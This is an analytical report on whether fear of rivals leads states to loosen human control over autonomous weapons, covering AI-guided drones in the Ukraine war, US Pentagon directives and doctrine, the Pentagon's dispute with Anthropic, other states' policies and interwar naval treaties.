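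The change under a deadline resembles gambling for resurrection, since a player who will lose on the next turn has little reason to save anything for later. But a model has no office or life to lose, and it may be imitating the leaders in the history books and thrillers it was trained on. Running one model 100 times is also more like asking the same adviser 100 times than watching 100 governments. Such a study can show how these models might advise a government, which would matter if armies began consulting them in a crisis.

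In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues tested whether language models can stand in for people. They had 107 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same players. The models resembled the experts overall but differed from them in particular choices, so a researcher could not safely replace the experts with models.

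The human players in that study faced a decision similar to that of the army at the river crossing. They had a new autonomous weapon that could fire automatically or be limited to helping with targeting, and later in the game it misfired. A game like this would test the argument directly if half of the players learned beforehand that Chinese weapons were already firing without approval. It would need many more players than most war games have. A researcher would have to collect about 50 independent decisions from each half to be reasonably sure of detecting a gap as wide as the one in RAND's survey, between 40% and 67%. If the players decided in teams of five, that would take about 500 experts.

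## The war in Ukraine: what pushed both sides towards autonomy

In 2025 a Ukrainian drone crew faced nearly the same problem as the army at the river crossing. Jamming had twice stopped another pilot's attacks on a Russian drone team hiding in warehouses at Borysivka, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). The next pilot, known as Lipa, flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Lipa chose a building and flicked a switch. The drone lost its radio link on the way down but still hit the building.

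Engineers had built something between a drone that waits for instructions and one that finds its own targets, so Lipa did not have to choose one or the other. Most of the autonomy that Russia and Ukraine have added since 2022 is of this intermediate kind, though both have also tested drones with more autonomy.

### From remote control to self-chosen targets

In the war's second month, Fortune (2022) described loitering munitions that could circle for up to 30 minutes. Some carried software that searched for particular kinds of target, but an operator watching the video still chose whether to attack. Both armies later used large numbers of small quadcopters at the front, which pilots steered through video goggles, and both jammed the radio signals the pilots depended on.

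A drone can get around jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, relaying signals through other drones, or switching to an onboard computer when the link fails. Only the onboard computer takes control away from the pilot. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale and began using relay networks in 2025, while Ukraine pursued onboard AI.

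Russia may have been first with onboard guidance as well. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates Russia's first use of machine vision to the Lancet-3 drone in mid to late 2023, and cites a Ukrainian announcement from February 2024. Such drones could follow a target after losing the signal but could not tell targets apart without help. The gap of about half a year does not measure how long Ukraine took to respond, because it compares Russia's use of a weapon with a Ukrainian announcement.

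The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics spent much of 2024 testing a module that lets a pilot lock a drone onto a target and let go of the controls. Early versions worked over the last 400 metres of a flight, and the summer 2025 version worked over the last 2,000. A quadcopter flying at 70 miles an hour, the top speed given in *Ukranian Drones*, a repost of the full Times article, covers those distances in about 13 and 64 seconds. If the link fails just after the pilot locks on, nobody can call off the attack during that time. The weapon remains semi-autonomous because a person still picks every target, and no rule had to change for this period to become five times longer.

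Both sides now use this kind of guidance routinely. Most of the figures come from its sellers and buyers. NORDA reported supplying more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025, and Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, though the total could still be small. The evidence for Russia's use is more independent, because Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that investigates weapons, has examined AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine shot down.

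Ukraine may have been the first to use drones that choose their own targets. In June 2026 a Ukrainian developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) repeats his account. He said ten quadcopters with no link to an operator searched for anything to attack. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and he put the result at "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, so the only source is Kokhanovskyy, who works in the drone industry.

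There is more evidence for Russia's tests. Ukrainian air-defence experts say Russia began flying self-targeting versions of the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, in May 2026, a few months after starting similar trials with another model, the V2U. On 6 July, about six Molniyas flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building and killed two men and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student.

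Later that month Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had just dismissed as defence minister, said Ukraine had tested a self-targeting drone of its own in strikes on occupied Crimea. The drone had not gone into mass production, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026).

| Step | Who moved first | When the other followed | Evidence |
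|---|---|---|---|
| Machine vision that follows a target | Probably Russia, in 2023 | Ukraine announced its own efforts in February 2024 | Independent analysis |
| Fibre-optic drones on a large scale | Russia | Ukrainian makers were exhibiting them by March 2026 | Press reports |
| Routine guidance after the link is lost | Unclear | Both by 2025 | Wreckage for Russia; manufacturers, officials and reporters for Ukraine |
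| One-off use of self-targeting drones | Ukraine, in mid-2024, if the developer is right | Russia, in early 2026 | One developer's claim; Ukrainian experts |
| Repeated tests of self-targeting drones | Russia, by May 2026 | Ukraine, by July 2026 | Wreckage and Ukrainian officials; a former minister's statement |

### What happened in Zaporizhzhia

Ukrainian officers suspected that the Molniyas were autonomous because they had no antennas and sent no signals. *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, Antena 3's Romanian version of the New York Times investigation, explains that this alone proves little, because a drone without an antenna may be following a programmed route. But such a drone would not need the small Nvidia computer, sold from $249, that investigators found in the wreckage. The Russians had not encrypted the computer, and Ukrainian officials say that specialists could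 therefore read the terrain images the drones used to navigate and the code for the objects they had been trained to attack.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the Times published photographs of two other drones, not the one that killed people. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators also recovered a module from the fatal attack. Nvidia confirmed what the photographed computers were, but the account of what the software did comes from Ukrainians, who have an interest in making Russian weapons look lawless. That account is detailed and plausible, but no neutral laboratory has published the code.

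Even by Ukraine's account, people made a large part of the targeting decision. They sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and the software then chose what to hit there, probably propane tanks. A lawyer could argue that the operators had selected the station's tanks as a specific group of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the American definition. If the Russian drone does count as autonomous, the Ukrainian company X-Drone may have had an autonomous drone earlier. Its founder said in 2025 that its software could guide a long-range drone to a distant area such as a port, then find an oil tank and hit it.

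The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are also weaker evidence against autonomy than they first appear. The drone failed to clear a building, rather than mistaking a student for a propane tank. A missile following fixed coordinates might have done the same, though a pilot might have seen the wall in time. Russian operators had also chosen to attack a petrol station in a city. Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei* describes petrol stations as a favourite Russian target in the preceding months. Testing a new weapon over a populated city is reckless by most of this report's measures, but Russia had shown little care for Ukrainian cities before its drones could select targets.

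Ukrainian technicians who spoke to the Times in 2025 called AI drones brittle and said they tended to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The Bumblebee's sales pamphlet claimed more than 70% direct hits with autonomous guidance. Both could be true, since even a skilled pilot can't steer a drone once the signal is gone. In one NORDA trial, the pilot's cursor passed over the van he was sitting in, briefly giving him the option to lock onto it, and he steered away. A drone that chose its own targets would have had to identify the van as friendly to avoid it.

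Defenders can also exploit the software's mistakes. In Zaporizhzhia they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. It is unclear from this whether a confused drone would fly on harmlessly or choose a worse target.

### Jamming, soldiers and money

Jamming explains most of the sequence. Nazar Bigun, a physicist who helped found NORDA, began working on autonomous guidance after pilots told him that fewer of their drones were reaching their targets. His reason would have been just as good if conscientious human pilots had flown every Russian drone. It relies on premise 2, that restraint reduces military effectiveness, but not on premise 1, that the rival is less restrained.

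An army can get around jamming without letting machines choose targets. Fibre-optic cable leaves the pilot in full control, and a drone that locks on before the link fails needs a person only to choose the target. Jamming is a stronger reason to let machines choose when the target is too far away for a cable, or when nobody can see it before the link fails. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off Starlink terminals that Russian troops were using without permission, and Russia relied more on relay networks. Its Molniya tests began about three months later. The loss of satellite links may have made self-targeting more attractive, but trials with the V2U started at around the same time or earlier, so the timing doesn't show whether it did.

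Pilots also became targets. Fedorov tied the push for autonomy to Rubicon, a Russian unit that hunts Ukrainian drone operators, in RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. But his immediate aim was to let operators fly drones from any city in the country, with autonomy to come later. Bumblebee crews have come close, with one hitting a Russian van from about 300 miles away over the internet. Flying from a safe distance keeps a person in charge as long as the connection holds.

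Ukraine has fewer people than Russia and has trouble recruiting soldiers. At a London conference in June 2026, Fedorov said that Ukraine would be at a disadvantage in a conventional war of attrition and had raised infantry pay to about $7,000 a month (Janes 2026). The following month, he told Kramer that robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible to save soldiers' lives. This motive is closer to the one Downes found, that states break rules to reduce their own losses, than to fear of an enemy's autonomous weapons.

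Autonomous guidance is also cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that it says adds 10% to 20% to the price of a drone and raises the hit rate two to five times. Even at the worst end of that claim, where an army pays a fifth more for twice as many hits, each hit costs 40% less. An army would want the module whatever its enemy was doing. (The company has an obvious reason to be generous with these numbers.)

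Fear of Russia's AI appears among the motives. In 2025 Fedorov said that AI-powered drones were at the centre of a new arms race and that Ukraine had to field them in large numbers quickly or risk defeat. By May 2026 he was calling autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" in an interview for *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026). These remarks are about having the weapons, and do not show that he would have kept people in charge of them if he had trusted Russia to do the same. His wish to take soldiers off the front suggests that he would not have.

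Russian specialists reacted to Ukrainian drones in much the same way. In spring 2025 a Russian drone manufacturer and a nationalist group that equips soldiers each published an analysis of the Bumblebee. The second analysis called it "a serious threat" and predicted no effective countermeasure soon. The specialists were alarmed that the drone flew through jamming. Lipa and other pilots were still choosing its targets, so the specialists feared an effective weapon, not an enemy who had given up human control. The Bumblebee also cannot explain the start of Russia's own programme, because Ukrainian military intelligence dates the V2U's first combat use to February 2025, two months before the first analysis.

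### Who loosened control under pressure

If desperation were the main cause, the side in greater trouble should have been the first to let its drones choose targets. Kokhanovskyy's story fits this. In mid-2024 Ukraine was outnumbered and fighting for Chasiv Yar, and it supposedly sent out ten drones set to kill anyone they detected. But it then seems to have gone two years without doing this regularly, even though it was slowly losing ground. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown that people were still militarily useful. That would count against premise 2, but the test may have shown only that the drones of 2024 were not good enough.

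By July 2026 the war had shifted in Ukraine's favour, according to Kramer. Russia was then testing self-targeting drones in waves over Zaporizhzhia, while Ukraine was running its own tests in Crimea. Russia's tests could fit the earlier pattern, in which the side under more pressure went further, but Ukraine's tests show that a state doesn't have to be losing to run them. Both sides may have begun their tests in 2026 because good enough computers had become cheap.

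The war gives mixed support to premise 4, that a state can drop its restraint quickly. Engineers needed more than a year to make drones that could reliably chase a moving vehicle, but removing the human after that was a smaller step. X-Drone's founder says his company has built quadcopters that can attack soldiers with or without a person in the loop. A pilot can call off an attack that the software has selected, but if communications fail, the drone could hunt alone. The Times could not establish whether this was happening. Enemy jamming could therefore end human control of such a weapon without anyone on the Ukrainian side deciding to give it up at that moment.

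### What the two sides say about human control

Ukraine officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person, but reports of the rule differ. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, which can't be right as worded, since Ukrainian drones do this every day. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, which fits the facts better and would allow the Crimean tests against fuel depots and equipment. At the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke, other officials said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. The defence ministry repeated in September 2026 that a human decides to use AI guidance, which is a weaker promise than that a human chooses each target.

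A pilot who tested the Bumblebee said that "we need to leave the final judgment to the human being". Senior generals have resisted Fedorov's plans, but mostly because they think he misunderstands trench warfare, so their resistance should not count as a defence of human control. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the manufacturer The Fourth Law, gives the clearest statement of the reciprocal argument. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), he says that if Russia uses AI to make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to use it in defence, "we've lost". He says machines decide in microseconds, while human control takes minutes, hours or sometimes days, and that a defeated Ukraine would have no chance to argue about ethics. His argument contains premises 1, 2 and 3, but it is conditional,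 and he sells AI for drones. His company says that people still select the targets.

Schmidt said that Russia and China had no doctrine of keeping a human in the loop, but he continued to support having one, and his engineers built the Bumblebee so that a person has to designate the target. Believing that the enemy lacks restraint has therefore not been enough, by itself, to make everyone on the Ukrainian side abandon their own. On the Russian side, wreckage can show what a drone was built to attack, but not why its makers let it attack without a pilot's approval. The Ukrainian sources for the Zaporizhzhia tests also do not know why Russia chose those targets.

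### How common self-targeting drones are

After UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, the Associated Press reported that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently had been used in some cases but not widely rolled out (carried by WFTV, 2026). That matches Fedorov's statement that Ukraine's self-targeting drone was not in mass production, and the small number of strikes that investigators have documented.

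It fits less well with a claim from the previous month. In UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, Serhiy Beskrestnov, who advises Zelensky on defence technology, says Ukraine detects dozens of Molniya drones a day near Zaporizhzhia that can navigate by landmarks and identify targets independently. If "dozens" means 30, that is about 900 a month in one sector, more than a few select instances. But observers on the ground can more easily see that a drone is sending no signal than whether a person chose its target, so some of those Molniyas may have navigated by themselves without choosing their own targets.

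The activists' summary is therefore probably right about the roughly 800-mile front as a whole, but it may be out of date for Zaporizhzhia and could soon be out of date elsewhere. Fedorov told Resilience Media that the ministry ultimately wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of frontline drones. This would not make them all self-targeting, but they would all have the hardware for it.

### The limits of one war

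We can't know how Ukraine would have acted if Russia had promised to keep people in charge of its weapons and kept that promise. Both armies faced the same jamming, bought the same kinds of cheap computer and captured each other's drones, so they would probably have moved in the same direction even if neither had cared about the other's rules. Morrow had the same problem with prisoners, since two armies can behave alike without necessarily reacting to each other. The Ukrainian tests reported in July also came too soon after the Russian tests of May 2026 to show a reaction, since Ukraine must have begun developing its drone earlier.

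The war is most informative about how an army loosens human control over its weapons while it is fighting. Ukraine and Russia did so in small steps that each solved a practical problem, and neither had to make a single major decision. A military lawyer might therefore be unable to identify when human control ended.

The war in Ukraine provides much less evidence about the risks of autonomous weapons in peacetime or a crisis than in wartime. A malfunctioning drone cannot start a war between armies already at war, and a strike that kills three civilians is unlikely to change the course of a conflict in which thousands have died. The same malfunction on the border between two nervous states could matter much more. Russia has nuclear weapons and Ukraine does not, so the war has not shown what would happen if drones from two nuclear powers fired on each other and neither government could tell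 whether a person had given the order.

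## Governments that cite their adversaries

Drone crews in Ukraine could see what jamming did to their weapons, but a government at peace has to decide how much control to keep before it knows what the next war will be like. American officials who argue for looser control often point to their rivals. They make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a rival's weapons are improving, which is a reason to build better ones. The other is that the rival lets its weapons attack without a person's approval, and only this claim amounts to premise 1.

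### Robert Work's warnings

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, made the second claim in November 2015, though only as a prediction. He told the Reagan National Defense Forum in California that authoritarian governments distrust their own people and would naturally move towards full automation. His evidence about current rivals was that the Soviet Union, which no longer existed, had planned to automate its network of sensors and long-range weapons.

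The following March, at a Washington Post event, Work made his promise not to delegate lethal authority and his remark that competitors might be more willing to. According to NZ Herald, he also made an exception to the promise, saying the United States would let machines act alone in things that "go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare". Jamming a radar kills nobody directly, but Work based the exception on speed. By that test, more decisions would pass to machines as weapons became faster, whatever any rival did about human control.

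He also said that the Pentagon would "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage". This approach makes sense for a secret weapon, but it weakens any reassurance about control. A rival that watches American operators approve strikes in an exercise cannot conclude much, because the Pentagon might be concealing a more autonomous mode.

Work left office in 2017 and became blunter about speed. "At what point is the human an impediment?" he asked in a 2019 interview with the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom. He said no human could keep up, so "you've got to delegate to machines". Yet Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’* reports that he told a conference the same year that unsupervised weapons which choose their own targets did not exist. He also said there was "absolutely no evidence" that a Western army would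 use one.

The two statements are compatible if Work was thinking of defence against fast missiles in the interview and of weapons that search for targets in the speech. But Israel's Harpy drone comes close to what he said did not exist. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Israel built it in the 1990s to hover over an area and attack radars independently, and later sold it to China and others. Work may have left it out because it attacks radars rather than people. Officials who disagree about whether a rival has autonomous weapons may only be defining the term differently.

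Software that gives advice worried Work more. He imagined a system in a Chinese command centre advising officers to strike first because the Americans were about to attack. People would still control every weapon, but a false belief about a rival could start a war.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Most autonomous weapons must pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development begins and one before troops receive them. Under the 2023 version, the department's top policy official and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The head of research joins them for the first review and the head of acquisition for the second.

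They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and that the weapon will attack only within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't keep to those limits, it must stop or request instructions from an operator. Engineers must also test it in realistic conditions, and lawyers must review it.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior reviews, and neither do supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. One of these supervised weapons is the Phalanx, an American naval gun that fires 75 bullets a second at incoming missiles and aircraft. The Center for Public Integrity notes that it had been on ships for about 30 years by 2019, which helped make naval officers comfortable with machines that decide to fire.

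The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to help them, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. Michael Horowitz, who presented the revision to reporters while at the Pentagon, called it "not a major policy change". The Arms Control Association thought the Pentagon wanted to make deployment easier by clarifying the review process. Clarifying the process can have that effect without a major change in policy, because manufacturers who know what reviewers want can satisfy them sooner.

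The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it can still prevent recklessness because it covers how they are tested, where they operate and for how long. None of its limits depends on what a rival does. However, the senior reviews can be waived for urgent military need, which a government could claim in peacetime if it feared its rival had got ahead.

### Doctrine, a memorandum and a new command

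American officials approved the new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg revealed it in June in the story carried by NDTV. The two reasons in the sentence about completely autonomous systems, the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI, both concern what weapons can do. The sentence contains no claim that adversaries have stopped supervising their weapons.

The sentence comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to the doctrine, a human initiates actions at present. It describes a future in which AI would initiate them "with human monitoring", so a person would watch attacks and perhaps stop them rather than approve them. The chapter also warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but supplies none. Elsewhere, the doctrine tells commanders to avoid relying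 too heavily on AI without human oversight, and an appendix warns that automation cannot replace human thinking.

A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, which supports the heads of the armed services, said the changes came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises, war games and forecasts. If so, no single discovery about a rival prompted them. The doctrine also contains new guidance on civilian harm. It appeared within weeks of the Pentagon announcing an investigation into a strike next to an Iranian naval base, which killed an estimated 120 children at a school.

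The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The Phalanx, an older automatic weapon, does both, so the statement can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes such weapons. A foreign government would therefore learn little from it about which American weapons can fire by themselves.

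Foreign readers may not receive the reassurance intact. Within a day, the Russian outlet 72news.ru had relayed the story in *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*. Its version kept the sentence about completely autonomous systems and the Pentagon's denial that AI selects targets, but it changed the promise that a human is always in the loop into a statement that a person is always "informed" of important operational decisions. No government would base its policy on one website, but the mistake is easy to make because "in the loop" can also mean "informed" in English.

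The clearest official version of premise 1 came on 5 June, when President Trump said in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that competitors were using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He gave no examples. He may have been thinking partly of surveillance, because the sentence covers intelligence as well as military uses and mentions civil liberties. In the preceding sentence, he complained that previous administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", which is a reason to loosen the rules even if China and Russia supervise all their weapons.

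The memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 fell on 3 September, and the president ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December. It may have issued one privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine, and the president also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate defence bill would regulate autonomous weapons, while a less detailed House version would direct the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind. It was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

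Parts of the memorandum discourage recklessness. The president required that military AI be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. He also ordered standard methods for testing AI and a plan that includes a place to test it. An army that followed these orders might adopt autonomous weapons quickly and still take reasonable care.

Hegseth's order for an Autonomous Warfare Command is mostly an example of arms racing, because the points he made in the speech announcing it are again reasons to own more drones. He said that war was changing faster than the process meant to support it, and that cheap computing and manufacturing had spread low-cost precision weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

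Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that officials planned to send the president a nominee to lead it by 7 January. A new command of this rank needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not act. The memo describes the command's mission as building and sustaining cheap uncrewed forces and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should have to spend more than the United States does.

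### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, gave it a chance to explain why it wanted fewer limits on its use of AI. Anthropic supplied the military with AI on condition that nobody use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to remove these limits and use the models "for any lawful purpose".

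In the *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, published in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. But he objected that today's most advanced AI is "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that proper guardrails do not exist. Anthropic said it had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

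Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the dispute followed a debate about Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system with weapons in space, SecurityWeek reports. The military wanted to give drone swarms and underwater vehicles more autonomy to compete with rivals such as China that could do the same, and he had come to see the company's limits as an irrational obstacle. He also said the military was working on procedures to allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

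Missile defence is a poor example of the reciprocal argument because a missile arrives just as quickly whether a person or a machine ordered its launch. Drone swarms are a better example, though Michael's concern that China could make its drones autonomous was partly a guess about the future.

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, which excluded the company from defence contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one on 25 September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* describes reasons that had little to do with China. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing things government users asked for, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had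 written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against a company open about its safety limits.

Each side accused the other of accepting unreliable weapons. Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon feared that it would fail to attack the right one. A state that expects to lose will probably worry more about a failure to attack, as the nuclear powers with weak early-warning systems do. That would make the Pentagon's reasoning more dangerous in a war than it is now, when nobody has to choose quickly between the two risks.

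Another judge, Rita Lin in California, had ruled for Anthropic in August in a case about a parallel designation under a different law. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her finding is about why the government punished Anthropic and doesn't settle why the Pentagon had wanted the limits removed.

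In a repost of The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, a former Trump administration official says the administration expanded Anthropic's contract in the summer of 2025 with both limits in place, then changed its position that autumn. He suspects Michael's arrival was the cause, although Michael had taken office in May, before the expansion. No public discovery about Chinese or Russian weapons explains the change. A secret discovery might, but a dispute inside the government over who should set the military's rules seems more likely.

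### China, Russia, Britain and Israel

In its 2019 defence white paper, China's government also cited a rival, accusing the United States of seeking absolute military superiority through new technology and warning that China's forces could fall a generation behind. It expressed fear of American weapons but did not suggest that Americans had stopped supervising them. China supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not, as Breaking Defense noted in 2019, on developing or building them. Its definition covers only weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started, so a drone with a working off switch would fall outside it even if it chose every target itself.

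Russia's diplomats defend autonomous weapons mainly on their merits. They have argued at the United Nations that such weapons can be more accurate than human operators and make fewer mistakes, and that no new treaty is needed. They accept that people should remain in control but want each state to decide what form that control takes, so Russia could test self-targeting drones over Zaporizhzhia without contradicting its policy. Vladimir Putin came closer to expressing fear in 2017, when he said that whoever leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world", though a country can worry about falling behind in AI without worrying about whether humans approve its rivals' strikes.

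Britain's position most resembles the American one. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI warned that adversaries might not accept the same legal and ethical limits, but concluded that Britain should keep its own. The ministry said it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons and that weapons which select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean that a person watches in real time, or only that a person sets the weapon's limits beforehand, a condition some autonomous weapons would meet. The Center for Public Integrity adds that Britain's Brimstone missile, from the early 2000s, can find vehicles and divide them up with other missiles, but that Britain has scarcely used its full autonomy. That is a real restraint, since the weapon already exists, but it may not last. 72news.ru mentions a Financial Times report that Britain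 may let AI choose targets in war.

Israeli officials say human judgment will always be part of any decision to use autonomous weapons, and they oppose a new treaty. In 2024 the Israeli army said its targeting software in Gaza only helped analysts, who had to examine each target themselves. Officials usually justify new weapons by pointing to the enemy's rockets, missiles and way of fighting, and seldom to how much autonomy the enemy gives its own weapons. The Harpy fits this pattern, since Israel built it to destroy radars. Israel's willingness to sell the drone to China suggests it did not much fear others having such weapons.

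All five governments cite threats, but in these statements only the United States and Britain say or suggest that a rival will exercise less control. Britain's warning did not lead it to loosen its rules at the time. Of the five, only the United States has made the claim and ordered a revision of its rules in the same document.

### Telling fear from pretext

Citing a rival helps persuade legislators, so officials have a reason to do it whether or not they fear one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official who truly fears a rival's autonomous weapons mentions them 90% of the time, and one who wants autonomous weapons anyway mentions them 70% of the time. If both motives were equally likely at first, hearing the argument would raise the chance that the fear is real from 50% to only 56%. An offer to keep requiring human approval as long as the rival does, with some way to check, would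 be stronger evidence. If 40% of frightened officials and only 5% of the others would make such an offer, hearing it would raise the chance from 50% to 89%.

Officials may also sincerely fear an adversary but would have acted the same way anyway, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the better choice whatever the other side does. Public statements rarely show what officials would have done without the fear, though some other kinds of evidence would help.

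| Evidence | If fear of the rival drives the decision | If the rival is a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Rules change after new intelligence about the rival | Rules change after an appointment, a budget request or a quarrel with a supplier |
| Scope | Officials loosen control only where the rival's autonomous weapons are a threat | Officials loosen control everywhere |
| Private papers | Officials argue among themselves about how much control the rival keeps | The rival appears mostly in speeches and requests for money |
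| Good news | Officials tighten control when they learn that the rival has | Officials find another reason to keep the looser rules |

Judging by its timing and scope, the Anthropic dispute looks more like a case of pretext, or at least of a decision with other causes. The Pentagon asked for every lawful use, which is much more than it would need to counter Chinese drone swarms. The targeting doctrine is harder to classify because it describes a war that has not happened. Private papers would resolve more of the uncertainty, but they can stay secret for decades, as did the instructions Eisenhower approved in 1959, which Americans could not read until 2001.

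Officials may also be sincere and mistaken. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper that urges the United States to move faster, first says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in individual drones, although Russia has come closest. Near the end, it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems" and learning from every engagement. The second passage may mean that the Russian drones are autonomous but not yet good at every step. An official who read only that passage would be more frightened than one who read only the first.

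The memorandum may help correct such mistakes, because in it the president told the intelligence agencies to give priority to studying foreign AI, including other governments' rules for controlling it. If they found that China kept people in charge of its drones, and the Pentagon responded by tightening its own rules or at least leaving them alone, that would be good evidence that the fear was real. But the president has already said what he expects, and intelligence agencies sometimes supply what their leaders expect, as the KGB did in 1983.

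A state can sincerely fear an adversary's weapons without adopting a reckless doctrine. The CSIS paper cites Russia to argue for experiments on American training grounds, where a malfunctioning drone would endanger few people. It also recommends that the directive cover software that picks targets for other weapons, which would put more systems through review. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used the urgent-need waiver, cut short a weapon's trials or widened a target set because of a rival's actions.

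The revised directive could supply such evidence. If the Pentagon exempts new weapons from realistic trials, or weapons that target people from senior review, it will have accepted more risk than its earlier rules allowed. If it keeps the tests and only shortens the paperwork, its critics will need other evidence of recklessness.

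## Arms agreements: past breakdowns and the present talks

If a government loosens control over its weapons because it expects its rival to do the same, an agreement that binds both should remove that reason. But fear of a rival can also lead governments to break agreements. In the past century, governments withdrew from or secretly violated several peacetime agreements limiting weapons, and that fear played a different part each time.

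### Battleships between the wars

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the five largest naval powers limited their battleships. For every five tons Britain and the United States could each have, Japan could have three, and France and Italy a little under two each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. A London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compare weapons limits since antiquity in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, and write that a main motive for the Washington treaty was to avoid an expensive arms race.

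Japanese naval planners thought they needed 70% of the American fleet's strength to defeat it if it crossed the Pacific, but the Washington treaty allowed them 60%. The shortfall mattered less while Congress kept the American navy below its treaty limits. In March 1934 Congress authorised building up to those limits. That October the Japanese navy began design studies for a battleship much larger than 35,000 tons, and in December Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. Japan demanded equality at a conference in London and walked out in January 1936 when the other powers refused.

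Japan left the interwar naval treaties without accusing anyone of cheating. It feared the American fleet, but it had also seized Manchuria in 1931 and wanted to act freely in China, so fear explains only part of its decision.

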